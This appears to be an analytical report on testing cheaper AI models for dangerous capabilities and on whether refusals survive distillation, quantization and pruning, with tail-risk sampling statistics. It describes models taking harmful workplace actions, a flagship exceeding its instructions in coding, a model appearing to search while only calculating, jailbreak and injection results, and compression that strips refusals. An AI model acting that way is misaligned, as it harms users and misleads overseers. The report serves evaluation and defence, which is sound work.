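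The calculation can badly overestimate what the small model can do if its success rate varies between tasks. A 5% average could mean that the model has a small chance of success on every task, in which case twenty attempts help a lot. It could also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, in which case twenty attempts don't help at all.

| How the small model reaches a 5% average | Tasks solved within 20 attempts |
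|---|---|
| 5% chance on every task | 64% |
| 25% chance on a fifth of tasks, none on the rest | 20% |
| 50% chance on a tenth of tasks, none on the rest | 10% |
| Certain success on one task in twenty, none on the rest | 5% |

In all but one of these cases, the flagship's single attempt at 30% is the better use of $10.

*Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study of repeated sampling by Brown and colleagues, found that DeepSeek's coding model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. If the model had had a 15.9% chance on every bug, five attempts would have been enough to fix about 58%, so its chances must have been much better on some bugs than on others. Even so, five attempts with it cost less and fixed more bugs than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time. Prices and models have changed a lot since then, but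 the study shows that a cheaper model can outperform a more expensive one at equal cost even when its attempts are far from independent.

Repeated attempts don't help a model that lacks an ability the task requires. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, in the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error had given the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. The median cost of a successful run was $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so the more advanced model can also get a result for less money.

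Testers can't easily tell a very low success rate from zero, and the difference matters when attempts are cheap. On recently disclosed software flaws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 31.5% of the challenges and GPT-6 Luna on none. Luna's input price was about a hundredth of Astra's. If both models used the same number of tokens per attempt and their output prices differed by the same ratio, 100 attempts with Luna would cost as much as one with Astra. Luna would then need a success rate of only 0.38% per attempt to match Astra. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, testers would need about 800 independent attempts without a success. Luna may well be unable to solve any of these challenges, but a few failed attempts at each aren't enough to establish that.

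Users also need a way to recognise a successful attempt. If the small model in the invented example produces 20 answers, one will be correct on average. Someone who can't check them and picks at random has a 5% chance of choosing a correct answer, the same as with a single attempt. Even a fairly good check loses much of the benefit of repeated attempts. If the user accepts the first answer that passes a check, and the check passes all correct answers but also 5% of wrong ones, the chance of getting a correct answer falls from 64% to about 45%. If the check passes 20% of wrong answers, the chance is about 21%, which is worse than one attempt with the flagship.

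In cybersecurity, a computer can often check whether an attack worked. ExploitGym counts an attack as successful only if the model retrieves a secret that the software generates during the test. An attacker can similarly test attacks on a private copy of the target software, where failures have little consequence and the target's owner doesn't see them. Repeated attempts on a live network are riskier because a failure can alert the defenders. OpenAI cites this risk as one reason it scores models on single attempts at attacking web applications, since some defences monitor for large numbers of attempts.

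Repeated sampling helps much less in biology, because checking whether a protein binds to its target, or whether a procedure works, can take laboratory time, materials and skill for every candidate. A model's low price does little to help someone whose main expense is laboratory work. OpenAI set its warning level for the protein-binding test at 30% partly because experiments are expensive and errors build up over many steps. A plan with five steps, each with a 30% chance of working the first time, succeeds about 0.2% of the time.

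The case for testing at equal cost is therefore strongest for cyber tasks with automatic checks. ExploitBench, another of OpenAI's cyber tests, gives every model five attempts at each flaw and combines the progress from all five, so it is less likely to miss an ability that appears only occasionally. But five attempts with Luna cost far less than five with Sol. A fairer test of what an attacker could achieve would give both models the same budget and let the cheaper one make more attempts.

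### How long small models take to catch up

OpenAI's ratings can be used to measure how long a dangerous ability takes to reach a cheaper tier. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) dates OpenAI's High biology rating for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, to July 2025. OpenAI gave its first High cyber rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The cheaper models Terra and Luna had both ratings when their limited preview began on 26 June, the date of OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

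| Threshold | First OpenAI model | First smaller model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, June 2026 | About 11 months |
| High, cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, June 2026 | Nearly 5 months |
| Critical, cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra, October 2026 | About 8 weeks |

The lag shortened each time, but three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the two High ratings for smaller models came with the same release. Terra is also a middle-tier model, and the cheapest tier had not caught up by September, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Luna below Critical.

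These are the dates when OpenAI released and rated the models, which may differ from when it could first have built a small model with those abilities. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, had no High rating, so OpenAI's small models reached that level between March and June. The lag was therefore about 8 to 11 months in biology and about 1 to 5 months in cybersecurity. OpenAI gave some of these ratings as a precaution, and a more cautious company could have applied the same label earlier.

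Benchmark scores give another estimate. In June, Luna did better on the hacking puzzles than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship in March. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, GPT-5.6 Sol (July's flagship) scored 37.3% and GPT-6 Astra (September's) scored 57.9%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-priced model, scored 50.3%, which is above Sol but below Astra. OpenAI's safety document for Terra, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated 26 October, so Terra overtook Sol on this test in about three and a half months.

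Google's cheapest tier improved about as quickly. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was 20.6 percentage points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its successor, released four months later, was only 3.4 points behind. Google used 3.1 Pro as the reference for both, although it was a far more reliable upper limit for the older model.

Flagships can improve just as fast, so an old flagship result is also weak evidence about the current one. Axios reports that OpenAI's score on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI then began planning its tests as though each new model could reach the High level. On ExploitBench, the score rose from 78.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra within two months. Because Astra's score was perfect, the test can no longer show whether a later model is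 stronger.

### When to rely on a reference model

OpenAI had good reason to apply Sol's Critical cyber result to Luna in July. Sol's multi-day runs already allowed for many attempts, and Luna was well behind Sol on simpler cyber tests. It's unclear whether Luna could have done better with a budget as large as Sol's, but OpenAI could have checked this on a few targets.

OpenAI's decision to skip Critical-level biology tests for GPT-6 Luna was also reasonable. The reference result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was more than two months old, but its age mattered less because OpenAI had compared the new Luna with Sol directly. It is also hard to check a large number of guesses in biology.

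Google's reliance on Gemini 3.1 Pro for most of Gemini 3.6 Flash's ratings was much harder to justify. Flash had already overtaken Pro on general benchmarks, so Google needed tests of weapons knowledge to show that Flash was still no more capable than Pro in that domain.

How long a developer can safely reuse a flagship's result depends on how quickly the developer's small models improve. At OpenAI's recent pace, a result more than about two months old is a poor basis for clearing a new small model without a fresh comparison. The comparison should include hard questions from the relevant domain and use the strongest configuration the developer sells. For cyber tasks, it should also allow the cheaper model as many attempts as the flagship's budget would buy.

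The comparison can go out of date even though a released model's weights don't become more capable. Better tools can improve the same model's results, and a price cut allows more attempts for the same money. When OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July, the same budget could buy five times as many attempts. In the invented example, a cut of that size would let the small model make 100 attempts for $10, raising its chance of at least one success from 64% to more than 99%.

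## Does safety training survive distillation and compression?

A cheaper model that is less capable than its flagship may still behave worse. It may have too few parameters to learn its safety training well. Distillation may have passed on only some of the flagship's refusals, or quantization or pruning may have damaged refusals the model already had. In OpenAI's own tests, its small models refuse about as reliably as its flagship, but in an independent test the cheaper model in most families was more willing to carry out harmful tasks. Distillation can weaken refusals and pass on unintended traits. Storing weights at 8 bits has had little measurable effect on refusals. At 4 bits the effect varies by model and method, and some models refuse more than before.

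### Safety scores by size and price

OpenAI ran the same tests on all three GPT-5.6 models without the surrounding safeguards, which makes a comparison by size fairly clean. Each score is the share of cases in which the model behaved acceptably.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions, connected apps | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Injected instructions, search and function calls | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
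| Severe biology requests | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| Dual-use biology requests | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Harmless biology requests (no needless refusal) | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.989 |

No model is safest on every test. Terra, the middle model, resisted injected instructions best, and Luna failed almost twice as often as Terra on the harder version of that test (10.3% against 5.4%). The card doesn't report sample sizes for these scores. A test would need about 470 attacks per model to detect the gap between Terra and Luna reliably. It would need about 16,000 prompts per model to distinguish Sol's 0.943 on severe biology requests from Terra's 0.950, so those two scores are best treated as a tie.

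The model's generation mattered more than its size. On the harder injection test, the cheapest July model did far better than GPT-5.4 Thinking, a flagship from March 2026 that scored 0.697. All three GPT-5.6 models scored below GPT-5.5's 0.958 on severe biology requests. OpenAI called this a slight regression. The three scores probably fell together because the models share much of their safety training.

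Size mattered more where safe behaviour takes skill. A small model can learn to decline a request for help with a pathogen but still lose track of which files it should leave alone. In a test of completing coding tasks without overwriting the user's changes, OpenAI's larger models generally did better than Terra and Luna on complex tasks. The larger models also tended to make fewer factual errors. On a health test for clinicians, Sol scored 60.5, Terra 57.7 and Luna 55.7.

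Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, tested 30 models from nine companies for harmful actions rather than harmful text. They wrote 108 clearly wrong workplace requests, such as leaking an employee's medical records, and gave each model 21 ordinary office tools. They varied the language, the social pressure in the request and the system prompt, for 6,480 trials per model. An AI judge decided whether the model had tried to take the harmful action.

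The six models in the most expensive of four price tiers had the lowest median rate of harmful action. But the median did not fall steadily as price rose, and models within a tier varied widely. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, at $0.24 per million tokens, acted harmfully in 0.56% of trials, while Sabiá-4, at $3.25, did so in 1.22%. The most expensive tier also included Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, so these tiers are a poor measure of model size.

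Comparing models from the same developer removes some of these differences. The table, based on Bonás and colleagues' published per-model counts, shows how often each model made a tool call that could change something and contained a real instruction. Across all 30 models, the judge rated about 95% of such calls harmful.

| Developer's range | Larger or dearer model | Smaller or cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
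| GPT-4.1 | 1.5% | 6.4% (mini) |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0% (Pro) | 2.4% (Flash-Lite) |
| Sabiá-4 | 1.2% | 6.2% (Sabiazinho-4) |
| GPT-OSS | 0.6% (120B) | 0.9% (20B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.3% (397B) | 2.6% (9B) |
| Qwen3 | 18.0% (235B) | 43.2% (8B) |
| Mistral | 8.7% (Large) | 8.1% (Small) |

The cheaper model acted more often in six of the seven ranges. In the Qwen3.5 range, the worst result, 5.0%, came from a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active for each token. It did worse than the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model. This suggests that the number of active parameters matters more than total size, but a single model family is weak evidence.

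A model that can't operate the tools will look safe in a test like this. To check for that, Bonás and colleagues paired 11 of the harmful requests with legitimate tasks that used the same tools. The models completed 82.8% of the legitimate tasks. The rate of harmful action rose only from 9.48% to 9.92% when the count was limited to pairs in which the model had shown it could use the tools.

The wording of the system prompt made about as much difference as the choice between a large and a small model. Models acted harmfully in 2.76% of trials when the prompt told them to refuse unethical requests, and in 13.64% without that instruction. A business that buys a cheap model and writes its own short prompt may therefore get much worse behaviour than the developer measured.

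The study doesn't establish that cheap models lose more of their safety outside English. In the cheapest tier, seven of nine models acted harmfully more often in Hindi than in English, but no comparison within any tier was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Each tier contained only six to nine models, and most models in the most expensive tier had rates too close to zero to compare. Individual models can still behave very differently across languages. With the ethical prompt, Llama-3.1-8B acted harmfully in 1.23% of English trials and 40.22% of Hindi trials.

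### What a student inherits from its teacher

The clearest tests of distilled models involve DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, so researchers could compare the models before and after distillation. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a distilled R1 model was less safe in every safety test than the model it was fine-tuned from. The paper recommends further safety training after distillation.

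*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested all six distilled models and found a smaller loss. On average, they identified risky content in Chinese with 74.00% accuracy, compared with 76.17% for the models they were built on. Extra safety training raised the distilled models' average to 83.12%, higher than before distillation. A model must recognise risky content to refuse it, but recognising it doesn't guarantee a refusal.

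These results may reflect R1 more than distillation in general. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 had not had extensive safety training and appeared substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. The students may have copied R1's readiness to answer, or fine-tuning on thousands of reasoning problems may have weakened their refusals regardless of the teacher. Training matched students on a safer teacher's answers could separate the two explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic also give their small models separate safety training. A developer that does this and distils from a well-trained flagship has reason to expect smaller safety losses than DeepSeek's students suffered.

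A student can also pick up traits that its training data don't appear to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. The basic experiment, as described in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) and in a replication, has five steps:

1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example with a system prompt telling it that it loves owls.
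2. They ask the teacher to do something unrelated, such as continuing sequences of numbers.
3. They remove any answers that refer to the trait.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers.
5. They ask this student about the trait, for example by asking for its favourite animal.

In the original experiment, the student named owls about 12% of the time before training and about 60% after, although it trained only on numbers. The replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), extends the design to favourite actors and politicians, to chess moves as training data, and to three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each student has a control trained the same way on answers from a teacher without the trait, because any fine-tuning can change a model's preferences a little.

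*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's trait corresponds to a direction in its internal activations, which slightly shifts everything it writes, including numbers. As the student learns to reproduce those outputs, its own activations shift in a similar direction. That direction has the same meaning in both models only if they started from the same weights, which explains why the trait transfers most strongly between copies of one model.

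Sources disagree about whether traits can pass from a teacher to a student built from a different starting model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that this kind of transfer, called subliminal learning, doesn't occur. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, published a month later, cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits did pass between models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Commercial distillation uses very broad data, so a developer shouldn't assume a different architecture protects the student.

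The risk is greatest when a developer prunes a flagship and then retrains it on the original's answers, because teacher and student then share weights. The effect can also be useful, since a student may inherit good traits too. But most of the experiments involve a simple preference, and a full set of refusal rules is much more complicated, so a developer can't count on refusals passing to the student through coding problems and number sequences.

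Filtering the training data is a weak defence. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering data by its meaning may not control which traits the student inherits. If testers find an unwanted tendency in a flagship, such as Sol's habit of exceeding its instructions in coding work, they need to look for it in every model distilled from that flagship, even if the developer removed every visible example from the training data.

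### How small rounding errors change refusals

Average benchmark scores can hide large changes in a quantized model's answers. If rounding turns 50 of a model's 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, 95 answers have changed, but accuracy has fallen by only half a percentage point. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes earlier studies that found this pattern in real models. In one, 5% to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong although accuracy fell by less than 2%. In another, which covered 50 quantized models, up to 21% of responses to questions about social bias flipped while overall bias scores hardly moved. Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

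Refusals are especially vulnerable to this kind of error. The first few tokens of a model's reply largely determine whether it refuses, and earlier work traced refusal mostly to a single direction in the model's activations. A small error early in the reply can therefore replace a refusal with a complete harmful answer. The refusal rate shifts unless such errors add as many refusals as they remove, and a general benchmark does not detect the shift.

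In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) separated these two cases in three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Kaya registered the main tests in advance and compared each compressed model with its original on the same prompts. In one test, Kaya gave the models 562 harmful requests and started each reply with a few compliant words to see whether the model would continue. In the other, the models wrote their own replies from the start to 400 jailbreak prompts.

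The 8-bit versions served as a baseline. Few of their replies matched the original model's word for word, and in Qwen2.5-3B the judge's verdict changed on about 54 requests (9.6%). But the changes went both ways, and the rate of harmful replies rose by only 0.7 percentage points, well within what chance could produce. The other two models also showed no significant change at 8 bits.

At 4 bits, the share of harmful or compliant replies changed in two of the three models, rising in one and falling in the other. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

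| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already started | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, default method | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 4-bit, MXFP4 format | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| 4-bit, AWQ method | Similar shift to the default | No such shift |
| 4-bit, Q4_K_M format | No shift | No shift |

After compression with the default method, Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. But it also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so its lower compliance doesn't mean it got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

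Kaya then tested whether any error of that size would have had the same effect. Shuffled or random errors as large as the rounding errors moved the models a few points either way, but these shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the real errors reversed the shift, and scaling them up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion. The shift therefore depended on the exact pattern of rounding, which differs for every model and method. With errors half the real size, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, although the probabilities it gave to ordinary text barely changed. Neither the number of bits nor a check on general quality would have predicted which versions were affected.

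This helps explain why earlier audits disagreed. Kadadekar found that refusal rates changed by up to 57 points in some compressed models, but by no more than 3 in any model in the Q4_K_M format. Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 compressed versions and found that no compression method was consistently the safest. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites research in which moderate 4-bit quantization preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness.

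In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that compression can affect some of a model's safety behaviours more than others. They tested Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts per benchmark. At 4 bits, its compliance with deceptive requests rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, while its score for following ordinary instructions fell by only one point. Compliance with plainly harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, a difference that could be due to chance with 300 prompts. Under AWQ, a different 4-bit method, that rate was 11.0%, also within chance of the original. The researchers suggest that subtle judgements suffer more than clear-cut refusals.

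The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, complied with harmful requests 77.6% of the time when quantized to 4 bits, up from 56.7%. But 42% of its responses were incoherent, often repeating the same phrase, and its score on a coding test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. Much of the apparent loss of safety was therefore probably a general breakdown of the model. A useful safety test should count incoherent replies separately, because they neither refuse the request nor help with it.

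Accuracy can be a misleading guide when choosing a compressed model, because a model can stay accurate while refusing fewer harmful requests. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B lost the least medical accuracy of any model at 4 bits (1.7%) but had the largest fall in refusals of harmful medical requests (17.8%).

### Cache precision and pruning

Compression can weaken a model's refusals without changing its weights. The KV cache holds the intermediate values that a model stores for each token. Storing them in fewer bits saves memory and lets the provider serve more users at once. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested nine models at six levels of precision and found no level that was safe for all of them.

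| Model | Precision at which refusals began to collapse | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 6-bit | 90.3% at 4-bit |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 15.2% at 4-bit |
| Llama | 2-bit | 58.1% at 2-bit |
| Gemma | 2-bit | 91.8% at 2-bit |

Compression sometimes damaged other abilities as well as safety. At 6 bits, Qwen's score on a test of following instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.8%, a drop that any routine quality check would catch. Mistral-7B is more worrying for a developer, because its loss of about one refusal in seven could go unnoticed in ordinary use. Larger models tolerated more compression. Mistral-Small-24B kept its refusals at 4 bits, but Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

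There is less evidence on pruning. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) removed the smallest 10% and 20% of weights and found that refusals weakened quickly, most of all in small models meant for phones and similar devices. According to the paper, many of the weights that support refusals are small, so this method removes them early. The damage varied a lot between models. Retraining after pruning could repair some of the damage, or add to it if the retraining data contain few refusals.

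### How far these results apply to commercial models

Most of the compression studies used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Commercial small models may be larger, and the cache results suggest that larger models can tolerate somewhat lower precision. Commercial developers can also train with the rounding applied and repair any damage before release. If OpenAI compressed Luna before running its safety tests, the published scores already reflect any effect of compression. Outsiders can't check this because they have no access to an uncompressed Luna.

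Open models differ in safety training as well as size, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size on safety. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, note that some developers of open models red-team them extensively while others do little beyond basic training in following instructions. They also suggest that in a model with 1 billion parameters, safety and language skills compete for limited capacity. Testing that idea properly would require giving models of several sizes the same safety training.

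Automated judges add another source of error, which can be larger than the effect being measured. Agnihotri and colleagues used two judges on the same harmful-request benchmark, with slightly different selections of prompts. The uncompressed Qwen3-4B's compliance rate was 14.7% with one judge and 35.9% with the other. In Kaya's test of started replies, the judge rated 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, compared with 38.3% under human labels. Many replies had hit a length limit just as they began to comply, and the judge tended to mark these as harmless. With the human labels, the 4-bit shift was 19.4 points instead of 6.2, but the 95% interval ran from 6.0 to 33.4. The shift was in the same direction with both kinds of label, though Kaya did all the human labelling alone.

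These problems affect estimates of how often a model misbehaves more than they affect comparisons between a model and its compressed copy. A judge that misses a third of harmful replies will usually miss them in both versions. The finding that 4-bit rounding can increase or decrease refusals is therefore fairly secure, but the typical size of the change in a commercial model is unknown.

### What to retest after each change

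How much a developer should retest depends on what it changed. The table covers only behaviour, because a model's capabilities need a separate comparison with the flagship.

| Change | Behaviour tests to run |
|---|---|
| New small model with its own training | Full set, in the main languages customers use |
| Distillation from a larger model | Full set, plus tests for any unwanted trait found in the teacher |
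| Pruning | Full set, after any retraining |
| Weights stored at 8 bits | Short comparison with the original |
| Weights stored at 4 bits or fewer | Comparison with the original for each method and format, including jailbreaks and harmless requests |
| Lower-precision cache | Same comparison, at the precision customers will get |
| Faster code, batching, exact speculative decoding | Check that the calculations match; a few safety prompts |

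To test a compressed model, a developer should run the same prompts on the original and compressed versions, then count how many answers change from refusal to compliance and how many change the other way. Looking only at whether individual answers changed will turn up many differences that don't matter, as Kaya found at 8 bits. An 8-bit version is a useful baseline for a 4-bit one. If about a fifth of the verdicts change between versions, roughly what Kaya saw at 4 bits, detecting a 5-point shift in the refusal rate takes about 600 prompts, and a 3-point shift about 1,700. Automated tests of that size are practical for every version a developer sells.

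The comparison should include harmless requests because a higher refusal rate after compression can look like an improvement. The compressed Llama model, for example, refused more jailbreaks but also more harmless requests.

For open-weight models, much of this retesting is left to people who didn't train the model. Anyone can make a 4-bit copy with a single command, and the copy usually keeps the original's name and safety claims. Developers could help by releasing an official compressed version with its own scores. They could also disclose which larger models they used in training, as Chae and colleagues recommend.

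## How much testing high-volume use calls for

A few hundred prompts are enough to show that compression has changed a model's refusal rate by five percentage points, but they reveal almost nothing about a failure that happens once in a million replies. Safety test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

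At a given failure rate, more traffic means more failures. Suppose a developer wants no more than 1,000 failures of some kind a day. A flagship that handles 10 million turns a day can fail once in 10,000 turns, but a cheap model that handles a billion can fail only once in a million. Demonstrating the lower rate takes 100 times as many samples, so the cheap model needs the larger test even if it is no more likely than the flagship to fail on any single request.

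### What a clean test can rule out

If a model fails at rate p, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 1% limit on Haiku 5.5's failure rate in Anthropic's election test comes from it.

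| Turns tested without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in a billion turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

The same formula gives the number of turns a tester must run to have a given chance of seeing a failure. OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, a tester would need about 35,000 turns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A test of 1,000 turns would have about an 8% chance.

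Measuring a rate takes far more turns than finding one example. A tester would need roughly 100 violations to estimate Sol's harassment rate to within about 20%, and collecting them would take roughly 1.1 million turns. Reliably detecting a 40% increase over that rate would take about 1.4 million turns from each of the two models. The 40% rise in prohibited sexual content that OpenAI forecast for Sol was easier to detect because the starting rate was about six times as high. OpenAI also used a loose significance test, which allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and didn't correct for the number of categories.

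The rule of three assumes independent trials. Collecting 100 replies to each of 100 prompts provides much less information than collecting one reply to each of 10,000 different prompts. If replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 replies to those 100 prompts are equivalent to only about 920 independent trials.

Graders introduce errors too. If an automated grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound after a test that finds no failures doubles to 6/n. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it adds 10 false violations per 100,000 turns, which is more than Sol's entire forecast harassment rate.

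Testers need far fewer samples if they know which requests cause the failures. Suppose one turn in 1,000 seeks something harmful, and the model fails only on those turns. If testers try 3,000 harmful requests and see no failures, they can put an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate for such requests, which is one in a million across all turns. Provided the test requests resemble what real users ask, 3,000 of them give the same limit as 3 million random turns.

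Multiplying a model's unsafe rate on deliberately difficult prompts by its traffic can give a badly wrong estimate of how many unsafe replies it will produce in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for harassment, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21.0% of OpenAI's hard prompts, but graders flagged only 0.063% of its replies in real use. For non-violent wrongdoing, the rates were 0.0% on the hard prompts and 0.0114% in real use.

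An outsider also needs to know how much traffic each model handles. OpenAI said the lowest reasoning settings cover most use but gave no figure, and even if they cover a large majority of use, they may not account for nearly all the failures. If 95% of turns ran at the lowest setting and the other 5% failed ten times as often, the higher settings would cause about a third of all failures. Without a traffic figure for Luna, an outsider can calculate its failures per billion turns but not per day.

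### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A model that refuses a question 999 times may answer it on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the share of replies that show an unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, which lets a developer forecast failures that a small test never produced. The method has four steps:

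1. Collect queries of the kind the model will face and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which makes very small probabilities easier to compare.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

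In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. Someone who repeated that last query would get a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

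Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its refusals removed wrote the queries, which they put to several models, including the cheaper Claude 3 Haiku. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones.

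They also generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then forecast how strongly the worst of them would push Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards misaligned choices, such as seeking power. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. This kind of test suits a cheap model, since thousands of businesses may write their own instructions for it. But the questions were multiple choice, and a model may act differently when it isn't given a list of options.

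Most of the misuse forecasts predicted the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any replies. But many other wordings could also help a real user, and to count those, the researchers had to draw at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in all.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to estimate a model's rate of harmful answers from fewer samples. The method alters the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. Testers sample from that version and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 50,000 times less likely under the original, then the original's harmful-answer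 rate is about one in 100,000. A tester could estimate that rate from a few hundred samples instead of several hundred thousand. The estimate will be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces the kinds of harmful answer that the original gives.

Extrapolating from the worst queries has larger weaknesses than the amount of sampling it requires. The forecast depends on only ten queries, so a slightly different test set can change it. Jones and colleagues assumed that users after release would send the same kinds of query as the testers, but attackers adapt to the model they are attacking. The experiments also went no further than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones spans six.

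### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation takes a random sample of recent turns from past ChatGPT conversations and has a new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. After release, OpenAI can run the same graders on real traffic to check its forecasts.

The main test in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The table shows the rates of six of them per 100,000 turns.

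| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

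OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 releases, though the worst errors were around ten times as large. The browser forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. An earlier run of the simulation, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), put harassment at about 47 per 100,000 turns, which was also too low.

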